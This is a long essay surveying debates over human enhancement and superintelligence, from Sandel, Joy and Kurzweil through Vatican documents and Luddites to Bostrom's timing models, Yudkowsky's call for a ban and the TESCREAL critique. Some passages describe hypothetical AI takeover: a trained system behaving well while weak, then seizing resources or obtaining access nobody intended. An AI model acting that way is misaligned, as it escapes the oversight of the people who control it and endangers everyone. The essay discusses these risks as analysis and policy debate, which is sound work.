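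He also made a political argument by analogy with insurance. Healthy people share the cost of illness partly because they don't know who will fall ill. Similarly, successful people who recognise their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards with the less lucky. If parents could buy talent, people would start to see its absence as somebody's fault. This prediction about behaviour has some plausibility, since people often judge smokers with lung cancer more harshly than other patients. But a society could allow enhancement and still keep its taxes and hospitals.

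In 2005 the philosopher Frances Kamm answered the moral argument by arguing that a person's bad attitude does not make their act impermissible. A doctor who wants to master nature may still be right to cure the patient. Sandel agreed that it is right to cure patients. He held that medicine honours nature's gifts by letting them flourish, and he defended research on embryonic stem cells, which many religious bioconservatives reject.

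### Joy, Kurzweil and the price of a ban

These four writers were concerned mainly with reproduction. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the case to machines in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which *Wired* published in April 2000. A conversation with Kurzweil had alarmed him. Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which might be enough to support machines as intelligent as people.

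Joy compared two generations of dangerous technology. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, so only governments have been able to build them. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might in time require little more than knowledge, and their products might copy themselves. A single accident or malicious person could then do as much damage as a war. Joy thought the only realistic response was what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He proposed inspections, and an oath by which scientists would refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction. He cited the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 and an international treaty banned in 1972.

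In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil replied to Joy that the dangerous research also produces cures and cheap energy, and that it consists of thousands of small, harmless-looking advances in many fields. Trying to stop them all would require a totalitarian state, he argued, and even that would fail because the work would go underground, where the least responsible people would do it and nobody would develop defences. The history of biological weapons gives him some support, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and then ran a huge secret programme. It also supports Joy, because many other countries gave up such weapons without becoming police states.

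Joy's and Kurzweil's arguments both depend on how easy a technology is to build. The easier it is, the more dangerous it is in private hands, as Joy said, and the more intrusive the policing has to be, as Kurzweil said. The most advanced AI systems today need enormous buildings and specialised chips, so inspectors could enforce a limit on them without searching people's homes. But Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns implies that the same computing power will keep getting cheaper, so a permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller machines.

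Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less about practical measures than their rhetoric suggested. Kurzweil accepted what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as refusing to build tiny machines that could replicate in the wild. In October 2005 he and Joy wrote an article in the *New York Times* condemning the US government for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

### The Vatican on bodies and machines

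The Catholic Church has produced the most systematic religious argument. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, the Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and Dicastery for Culture and Education issued a note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*. *Antiqua et Nova* begins by encouraging science and technology as part of humanity's collaboration with God in perfecting creation.

The dicasteries then dispute the meaning of intelligence. Engineers usually define it by results, as in the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The dicasteries say human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, grows up among other people and wants to know the truth for its own sake. On this view, a machine could match human results in every field and still not think. In a footnote, they reject transhumanism because it treats the body as a hindrance, whereas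 they consider the body part of who a person is. Their practical rule is that AI should be a tool that complements human intelligence rather than replaces it.

The argument that machines merely process symbols and do not really think answers those successionists who regard a machine as humanity's rightful heir. It does much less to address the danger a machine could pose, since a system that does not think could still take control of a power grid and leave people without electricity.

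In March 2026 the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) with Pope Leo XIV's approval. It calls the transhumanist search for immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant". Yet the commission does not condemn the wish to surpass oneself, which it considers part of human nature. It recalls that Dante used the word *transumanar*, going beyond the human, in the first canto of his *Paradiso* to mean union with God, which comes by grace. The commission objects to seeking a substitute by technical means, and warns that the attempt to become superhuman may leave people in a "subhuman" condition.

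The commission's most original argument concerns disability. It holds that dependence and vulnerability are part of every human life, and that a disability can become inseparable from a disabled person's identity. A movement that describes every bodily limit as a defect may teach people to see disabled people as defective. The commission admits that the subject is sensitive, and says that God does not directly will congenital disabilities. Transhumanists can reply that surgeons repair damaged hearts without despising the patients, and that someone who hopes to keep a healthy body for two hundred years hardly sees it as a prison. They can add that if dignity is a gift that nobody has to earn, an enhanced person would have it too. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to contempt for unenhanced people than to enhancement itself.

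Both documents treat artificial general intelligence with suspicion. The commission criticises the race towards it for a lack of caution, but also describes the goal as far off and expects it to depend on quantum processors, which today's leading systems do not use. Pope Francis asked the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024 to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The Church is much stricter about reproduction than about AI. The 2008 Vatican instruction *Dignitas Personae* rejects cloning, in vitro fertilisation and genetic enhancement, but accepts gene therapy on a patient's own body cells.

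According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it ten days later. He signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended workers' rights to a just wage and to form associations during the industrial revolution. Leo XIV has said that he chose his name in reference to that letter and to AI as "another industrial revolution".

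### Transhumanism as a rival religion

The American writer Joe Allen reached a larger and angrier audience. His *Dark Aeon* (2023) presents transhumanism as a religion that competes with the older ones. Its believers expect a superior intelligence to arrive, as Christians expect God. They hope to escape death by repairing the body or copying the mind into a computer, and they look forward to a singularity that will divide history in two. Allen's political objection is that these believers are few and very rich, that they own the companies that build the technology, and that everyone else will have to live in the world they make.

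Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, has made this argument on his podcast. Salon quotes him accusing the heads of the AI companies of pursuing "their own efforts for eternal life", as well as money and power, because they do not share the beliefs of the Judeo-Christian West. Bannon has also called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit. Allen told Salon that Bannon meant this more literally than Allen would. He also described a large group of traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims who are deeply apprehensive but do not go as far as conspiracy theorists such as Alex Jones.

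The comparison with religion is fair to de Garis's Cosmists and to Julian Huxley, who wanted transhumanism to be a belief that people could live by. But a resemblance to religion does not make a forecast false. Whether machines will surpass human intelligence does not depend on the beliefs of the people predicting it, just as a cure for Alzheimer's disease would work equally well if the chemist who found it hoped to live for ever. The charge is also odd coming from people who want public life to follow their own religion. The political half of the argument holds without the theology, because nobody voted for the people deciding how quickly to build superintelligence, and their products affect those who never agreed to use them.

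Populists disagree about what to forbid. Bannon says that the AI builders "must be stopped", and in October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025), an essay from the populist right, argues that AI is here to stay and that humanists should try to limit the harm. It says that Leo XIV expressed this view best. The pope wrote that technological innovation "can be a form of participation in the divine act of creation", and asked the builders of AI to exercise moral discernment. Marc Andreessen replied to him with a mocking picture, which he later deleted.

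The essay divides the American right into humanists and transhumanists, and places Vice President JD Vance among the transhumanists. It cites his connections with technology investors and his remark that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. This evidence makes him an accelerationist, at least on regulation, but it does not show that he wants to overcome ageing or merge with a computer. Populists who use one word for both positions treat a disagreement about regulation as one about the soul.

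### Who controls the machines

Much of the concern in *Chronicles* is about work. It cites a finding by the research firm Revelio Labs that American entry-level job postings had fallen by about 35% since January 2023, and attributes a significant part of the fall to AI. Interest rates were also high for much of that period, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, so AI's share of the fall is uncertain. But the argument about machines and work is two centuries old and does not depend on this figure.

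The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery from 1811. Their name now unfairly means a person who hates technology. The stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire worked with complicated machines every day. They smashed knitting frames that employers used to make shoddy goods, cut wages or replace trained workers, and often left other frames alone. One letter of 1812 threatened machinery "hurtful to Commonality". Parliament responded by making frame-breaking punishable by death.

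Their modern heirs argue that a machine's effects depend on who owns it and who decides how to use it. The same program can help a nurse with her notes or help a hospital employ fewer nurses. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Salon that talk of superintelligence helps AI companies raise money. In *Power and Progress* (2023), he and Simon Johnson argue that societies can steer technology towards tools that make workers more valuable. The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 won terms of this sort, which let a writer use AI if the studio agrees but bar the studio from requiring it.

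The best reply is that the Luddites' grandchildren were better off because mechanisation went ahead. Cloth became cheap, new industries grew up and wages eventually rose. Andreessen made the same point with Nordhaus's estimate of how little of the gains innovators keep. Both claims concern the long run and the average person. The economic historian Robert C. Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by 12%, so many weavers died before the benefits arrived. Superintelligence also may not repeat the pattern. Displaced weavers or their children found other work because some work still needed people. Workers won much of their share of the gains by striking, and they would lose that power if machines could do everything better and more cheaply.

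Most people who make the labour argument would forbid very little. They want bargaining rights, limits on surveillance at work, and a say in what their employers install. Some neo-Luddites are more radical. In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes towards a neo-Luddite manifesto, in which she wrote that "Neo-Luddites are not anti-technology" but called for dismantling nuclear power, genetic engineering, television and computers.

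### The rejection of industrial technology

Only a small movement rejects modern technology as a whole. It takes much of its theory from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, whose *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954. Ellul used "technique" to mean every method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, in offices and schools as well as factories. He argued that technique had become autonomous, because competition forces everybody to adopt a more efficient method once it exists, and the problems it causes call for further techniques. In his view, nobody controls this process, so it makes little difference whether good or bad people own the machines. Ellul, a Protestant lay theologian, wanted people to recognise their condition and recover some freedom within it, and he had no programme for destroying industry.

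Theodore Kaczynski, a close reader of Jacques Ellul, killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995 and argued in his writings for a revolution against the whole industrial system. Anti-Tech Resistance, a group founded in France in 2022, draws heavily on his books but works in the open and is known only for legal forms of protest. Its members hold that technology is never neutral and that reform cannot succeed, because the parts of the system depend on one another. They think this dependence also means that a failure in one part could spread until industrial technology collapsed. They would give up everything that has followed from the industrial revolution and return to pre-industrial tools.

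Ellul's account of competition deserves to be taken seriously, and accelerationists say something very similar when they argue that no country can let itself fall behind. But a collapse of the kind the group hopes for would probably kill billions, including most of the people whose freedom it was meant to restore. Nearly half the people alive depend on food grown with industrially made fertiliser, and cities cannot get clean water without pumps and treatment works.

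Anti-Tech Resistance is also dissatisfied with other critics of AI. In February 2025, when governments and companies met in Paris for an international AI summit, the philosopher Éric Sadin organised a counter-summit and invited the city's mayor, Anne Hidalgo, to speak. Anti-Tech Resistance held its own counter-summit and disrupted Sadin's, accusing Hidalgo of being a pro-AI technocrat, and she cancelled her talk.

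## Transhumanists who want superintelligence delayed

Many of the best-known people who warn about superintelligence hope for a cure for ageing, enhanced minds and a civilisation spread across the galaxy. They fear that a badly made superintelligence would prevent all of this. They share most of the accelerationists' hopes but disagree with them about timing. Anti-Tech Resistance, by contrast, wants to stop AI so that people can go back to pre-industrial life.

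### From the Extropians list to the warnings

Bostrom, who helped devise the reversal test, also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the most prominent advocate of a halt, was active on the Extropians mailing list, where Max More and others debated future technology in the late 1990s. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes him as a former evangelist for superintelligence. According to Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, he forecast in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, and later expected his own team at the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence by about 2010.

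The New Statesman (2025) divides Yudkowsky's thinking into three stages. At first he was ecstatic about the superhuman minds he had read about in Vinge's work. Then he accepted that such a mind might be dangerous, but thought researchers could align it, meaning give it goals compatible with human ones. The magazine reports that he now rejects the possibility that anyone could ever align an AI, but this overstates his view. He and his co-author Nate Soares write that the problem "is possible to solve in principle", though they think nobody is close to solving it.

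The people building AI came out of the same small circle. Transformer's *Book Review* recounts that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of DeepMind, to their first major backer, Peter Thiel. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that Yudkowsky did "more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Yudkowsky had spent years persuading people that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else, and someone who believes that may decide to build it as easily as to prevent it.

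### The price of delay in 2003

Accelerationists say that delay means lost lives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the loss two decades before Andreessen's manifesto, and his figure was far larger than anything Andreessen claimed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10^13 stars. Bostrom assumed that an advanced civilisation could use each star to power 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10^38 simulated people at a time, so each century of delay in settling it means about 10^38 fewer lives, or 10^29 fewer every second. Bostrom also gave a lower estimate for readers who doubt that anyone could live in a computer. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives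 a second.

Extinction would prevent all future lives, whereas delay would prevent only the earliest. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the usable future lasts one billion, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of it, the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom concluded that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. No realistic AI policy could cause even a thousandth of that delay, so by this argument safety matters far more than speed.

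The result depends on giving full weight to people who do not yet exist and on not discounting the distant future. In the essay, Bostrom also considered someone with a "person-affecting" view, who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway. For that person, extinction mainly means that everyone alive loses about 40 years of life, which would be a terrible disaster but comparable in scale with poverty and disease. Such a person would also want technology to advance quickly enough to save people from old age, and would have to weigh this against the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the same point, according to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27*.

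### Counting only people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out the person-affecting case in detail. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without it, L1 the number they would have if it went well, and p the probability that it kills everyone at once. Launching gives an expected (1 − p) × L1 years, so it beats never launching when

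p < 1 − L0/L1.

He sets L0 at 40 years, roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. For L1, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which gives roughly 1,400 years. The threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. A person who wanted only to maximise expected years of life should accept up to a 97% chance of dying immediately.

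This threshold depends heavily on L1, the remaining life expectancy with superintelligence. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would fall to 33.3%. It also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom gives a version in which each year counts for 3% less than the one before, and his formulas then give a threshold of about 44%. He also allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them.

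In any case, beating "never" does not make "now" the best date. Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, while one person in 40 dies annually of other causes. Without discounting, Bostrom's formula gives these results for an average person alive today:

| Launch date | Chance that the launch kills everyone | Chance of living to see the launch | Expected years of life left |
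|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| In 1 year | 45% | 98% | 752 |
| In 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| In 30 years | 2% | 47% | 668 |
| Never | – | – | 40 |

Waiting one year lowers the risk from launching superintelligence by five percentage points and carries a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, so the delay is worthwhile. Each further year removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so the benefit of waiting shrinks while the yearly chance of dying stays the same. After 9.4 years, further delay does more harm than good. Someone who waited 30 years would face a nearly safe launch but would probably die before it happened.

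The best delay depends on the assumptions. If the risk starts at 20% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is only eight months. The wait is shorter when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted for online discussion appears to contain a mistake in its table of delays. With safety improving by 1% a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years for starting risks of both 80% and 95%, but Bostrom's formula gives 31.4 years for 95%. This does not affect his general conclusion.

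In a more realistic model, he splits the wait into two stages. In the first, before anyone has built the dangerous system, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. In the second, they can test the system itself and even use it to help with the testing, so he expects a few months at that stage to improve safety more than the same time earlier. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means reaching the capability quickly, then being ready to pause for months or a few years before full deployment. In many of his scenarios the best policy is to speed up the first stage. He therefore agrees with the accelerationists about the next few years, but with the cautious about the critical period before full deployment. His approach depends on somebody being able to recognise when that period has arrived and persuade the leading company to stop.

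Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, push the work into secret military projects, or become a permanent ban. He worries too that campaigning for a pause could radicalise some people and polarise attitudes so badly that institutions could no longer pass sensible safety rules. Critch and Krueger had feared that politicisation would make warnings harder to hear, whereas Bostrom's concern, which he presents only as a possibility, is that the warnings could help cause it.

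### Objections to the surgery comparison

Bostrom had already set out the paper's reasoning in 2003, though Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) treats the paper as a striking change from the caution of his 2014 book. He changed which moral view he worked out at length, and that choice still matters when companies are racing to build the technology. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper accelerationist and says the prospect of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares. He complains that explicitly restricting the argument to existing people allows Bostrom to disown the recommendation whenever anyone objects.

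Häggström's better objection is that a patient consents to surgery, but nobody has asked the world's population whether it wants superintelligence. He thinks the builders should at least have the agreement of a solid majority, and he doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess that a survey could test. Bostrom replied to a similar point that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not show that anybody has permission to act on it.

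Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised other objections in the online discussion. Jan Kulveit argued that living people want their children to flourish and the world to continue, as well as caring about the length and quality of their own lives. Another reader pointed out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to stake everything on a slim hope of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out as a result. A third noted that the model includes no outcome worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the machines. Bostrom answered that he would defend the person-affecting view only as one part of a more complicated view of ethics.

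One objection came from within transhumanism, where some people arrange for cryonics, the freezing of their bodies after death in the hope that future doctors can revive them. The argument was that if cryonics has even a modest chance of working, a person who dies during a pause has not lost everything, and that cryonics, unlike a failed superintelligence, endangers nobody else. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but added that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen and that research on ageing has been slow.

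Bostrom's model also favours an earlier date for people who are old, sick or poor, because they have less to lose and less time to wait than people who are young and comfortable. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might therefore persuade such people to launch a system they would otherwise have held back, so sharing the techniques would not always make humanity safer.

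### Yudkowsky's case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* clarifies that the title's claim applies to a superintelligence built in anything like present circumstances, with anything close to current techniques.

Those techniques are central to the argument. Engineers train a modern AI, a very large network, until it behaves well, rather than writing out its goals, and they cannot tell from the finished network what its goals are. Yudkowsky calls such a system a black box. Its good behaviour while it is weak does not show what it will do once it is far more capable than the people testing it. He thinks that very few of the goals it might have acquired would require keeping humans alive, and that a superintelligence with any other goal would take the matter and energy people need, even if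 it did not hate them. If it were cleverer than everyone trying to stop it, they would not get a second chance.

He therefore wants a worldwide ban backed by force. In one scenario he has described, the United States and China agree that nobody may build superintelligence, North Korea builds a data centre for it anyway, and the two powers bomb the site with conventional weapons. He would count even a conventional war as a success if humanity survived it.

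His plan for once the ban is in place is transhumanist. He has some hope that scientists could make people more intelligent, and that these people could then work out how to build a safe machine. He argues that many humans are friendly to begin with, and that one can check whether they still are after becoming more intelligent. He and Soares suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses, according to Bostrom. The geniuses would first have to grow up, so the ban would have to last for decades. Kass and Habermas might welcome the ban, but they would oppose the human enhancement it was meant to allow time for.

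### More's reply

Yudkowsky defended this position on 9 January 2026 in an online discussion organised by Humanity+, formerly the World Transhumanist Association. The other speakers were Max More, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More, who had all known him since the Extropians list. In *AI and Human Change*, her invitation to the event, Vita-More (2025) complained that the debate had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration".

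More applied his old argument about the delayed drug to AI: everyone alive is dying of old age, so banning something that could help also causes deaths. This is correct, but it doesn't settle whether to delay, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. In Bostrom's model, if the chance of catastrophe is 99% and safety research is making no progress, the right decision is never to launch. If research reduces that risk by 1% a year, the best wait is more than 35 years. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger can therefore accept all of More's points about ageing and still reach Yudkowsky's conclusion.

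More therefore disputed the estimate. An unsigned summary of the recording, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), reports that he found the book compelling as a story but not as a proof. He asked why AIs with different designs and training would all turn against people, and why none of them would make trade-offs or settle for less than everything. Yudkowsky replied that having many goals does not make a mind generous, and gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many things but does not want to give you personally a billion dollars.

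That shows why a variety of goals isn't enough, but not that every superintelligence would be both willing and able to kill everybody. Lawfare points out that the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Yudkowsky and Soares make their task harder by insisting on near-certainty. The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* implies that a much smaller risk would justify a long delay.

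Much as Kurzweil had warned Joy, More also warned that only a global authoritarian regime could enforce a ban. Yudkowsky's scenario relies on powerful states threatening weaker ones, not on watching every citizen. Sandberg thought treaties often have more force than people expect, but added that AI would get harder to monitor as smaller machines became able to run it.

Sandberg's own position was somewhere between the two. He favoured several layers of imperfect protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up, and accepted that they would eventually fail. He suggested that AI might need a mix of top-down control, as used for nuclear weapons, and the work of many separate companies and experts, as used against computer viruses. Layered protection works well against accidents but is less reassuring against an opponent intelligent enough to look for a way through every layer.

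Vita-More thought that people should give some weight to the preferences of AI systems instead of simply controlling them. On her website she argues that Yudkowsky's thought experiments treat a possible outcome as inevitable. The best known of those she criticises is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

### Whether shared origins make one camp

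Yudkowsky, the supposed doomer on the panel, was the one who placed his hopes in enhanced human intelligence. He told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences", according to Stellar Moments. Mindplex's reporter, who places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", nevertheless described the event as evidence of growing tension between "doomers" and transhumanists.

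Transhumanists had already argued about whether there were only two sides. In 2023 More published an essay that set existential risk against existential opportunity, and the futurist David Wood (2023) replied in *The rise of AI* that the essay implied humanity had just two choices. More disputed that reading. Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist who has spent decades trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), sounds more partisan. *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his reply to the book, contrasts his own work on AGI systems with Yudkowsky's years of "scheming how to stop or prevent them".

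Some critics think the two sides share an underlying goal. The philosopher Émile Torres, who helped to coin the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism and several related movements, argues in Truthdig that Yudkowsky and Soares want superintelligence as much as the companies do, only later. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute wrote in 2024 that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic". Torres adds that such people count any posthuman descendants as part of the "humanity" they promise to save, so they could regard the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as a success. Yudkowsky has said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create godlike beings who cared about one another, but he also said that people do not face this choice.

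Torres is right that Yudkowsky shares other transhumanists' hopes for the distant future, and bioconservatives have good reason not to treat Yudkowsky as a permanent ally. But people who share those hopes can still disagree about what to do now. If a government proposed to stop work on superintelligence this year, Torres and Yudkowsky would both support it, while More and Goertzel would oppose it. Torres and Yudkowsky would disagree about the ban only if researchers showed that they could build a superintelligence safely. Yudkowsky would then want them to go ahead, but Torres wants the ban to be permanent, believing that nobody can control such a machine for long and that the posthuman future would eliminate our species anyway.

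## Positions that fit neither camp

Torres charges that Yudkowsky wants the same posthuman future as the AI companies, only later. The charge is part of a larger theory about where the argument over superintelligence came from. Several other writers also reject the two-camp picture, but they agree on little else. Some think the two camps are one, while others think both are wrong about how quickly AI will change the world.

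### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who studies bias in algorithms, invented the word TESCREAL while writing a paper that the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the movement around Max More's institute. Singularitarians are transhumanists who expect the singularity to deliver most of what they hope for, and modern cosmists such as Goertzel want minds to spread through the universe and re-engineer it. Rationalists try to reason better, and many gathered around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Effective altruists use evidence and arithmetic to do as much good as they can. Longtermists hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important things about our actions.

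Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a June 2023 essay by Torres, argues that these seven movements form one worldview. Its believers look forward to immortality, abundance and trillions of posthumans among the stars, and expect AGI to bring these about. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres said that accelerationists and "doomers" differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone.

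The evidence for shared origins is good. Julian Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and ran an institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Religion News Service (2026) reports that Torres has since extended the argument to all the leading AI companies in a forthcoming encyclopaedia entry, and calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

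Gebru and Torres also say that both camps draw attention and money away from harm that AI is already doing, much of it to minorities. Their remedy, as summarised in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), is to build well-scoped systems. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays, unlike a machine that is supposed to do everything, because they know what it is for and when it has failed.

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts part of Gebru and Torres's thesis. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that minds descended from ours should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice at once that both parties believe in elections and free speech. The comparison is fair to Gebru and Torres, but it shows the limits of their thesis, because it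 still matters a great deal which party wins.

The label is also loose. Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later in the same essay as anyone linked to more than one. Under the first definition, any two TESCREALists share at least one ideology, because each endorses at least four of the seven. Under the second, they may share none, as when one is a transhumanist and cosmist and the other an effective altruist and longtermist. In the conversation, Gebru herself said that people in the last three movements need not be transhumanists. She thought the movements were united by a wish to maximise some kind of utility, but Torres replied that transhumanists, effective altruists and longtermists need not be utilitarians.

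People who share the TESCREAL label can want opposite policies, so the label does not predict whether someone would support a bill to restrict AI. Yudkowsky wants a ban enforced by bombing if necessary, while Andreessen thinks people will die if AI is slowed. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets and do not want to become posthuman. Brennan adds that Torres's moratorium would need some threat of force behind it, as Yudkowsky's treaty would.

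Neither the link with eugenics nor the resemblance to religion makes the forecasts false. But the link is a reason to look for faults carried over from eugenics, such as a habit of ranking people by intelligence. Torres has found examples, including a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s and later apologised for.

The philosopher Seth Lazar, quoted by Religion News Service, complains that the thesis ignores other strands in the history of AI. The profit motive is an obvious one, and Torres agrees that it drives Microsoft and Google. The claim about distraction is more useful than the claim that the seven movements share a lineage, because it would matter even if they had nothing in common, and researchers can test it experimentally.

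Prospect notes that Andreessen's manifesto attacks people concerned with "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", which is roughly Gebru's field. The same list of enemies includes "existential risk", so Andreessen groups Yudkowsky with Gebru, although she groups him with Andreessen.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think both camps greatly overestimate how quickly AI will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, that people can stay in control of it, and that governments can manage it without drastic measures. By "normal" they do not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

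They separate several stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, customers start to use them, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. The last stage can take the longest. Early factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and redesigned the building and the jobs.

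Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, an American hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. When outside researchers checked it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect experiences like this and existing safety rules to make hospitals and airlines cautious.

For the same reason, they would put many safeguards outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, but email filters and banks can look for fraud whoever wrote the message. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because a failure at one of them would then affect everybody. They agree with e/acc supporters about concentrated power, although they want ordinary regulation and the accelerationists mostly do not.

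Anyone who expected AI methods to stall was wrong. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main forecast was about adoption, and more capable AI does not by itself make organisations such as hospitals change how they work. Most American businesses still do not use AI, which fits their view, though adoption could still rise rapidly.

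Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is weakest on uses of AI that need no outside customers. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for a hospital or a regulator, and AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies. If that work produced much better models, AI could improve quickly while most offices carried on as before. Yudkowsky's scenario requires only one superintelligence in one building. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that intelligence is not the same as power, and that what a machine can do depends on what people connect it to. That is a good reason to limit its access, but it is less reassuring if companies are competing to give their systems more access, or if a system is clever enough to obtain access nobody intended.

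Slow adoption supports Narayanan and Kapoor on jobs and economic growth, because change there requires many people to alter how they work. It is weak evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, which might involve very few people.

### Speeding up the defences

In a 2002 essay on existential risks, Bostrom argued that governments and researchers should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. He called this differential technological development. It fits neither side of the quarrel between accelerationists and their opponents, which often sounds as if the only choice were whether to speed up or slow down technology as a whole. Even if two inventions are both bound to arrive, the order may matter. For example, Bostrom wanted defences against weapons made with nanotechnology to be ready before many countries or groups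 could build the weapons.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more political form in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, published a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He called his position d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology, but he takes the risk of extinction seriously and fears the kind of world government that might try to prevent it. He favours defensive inventions because they can make people safer without giving anyone power over them.

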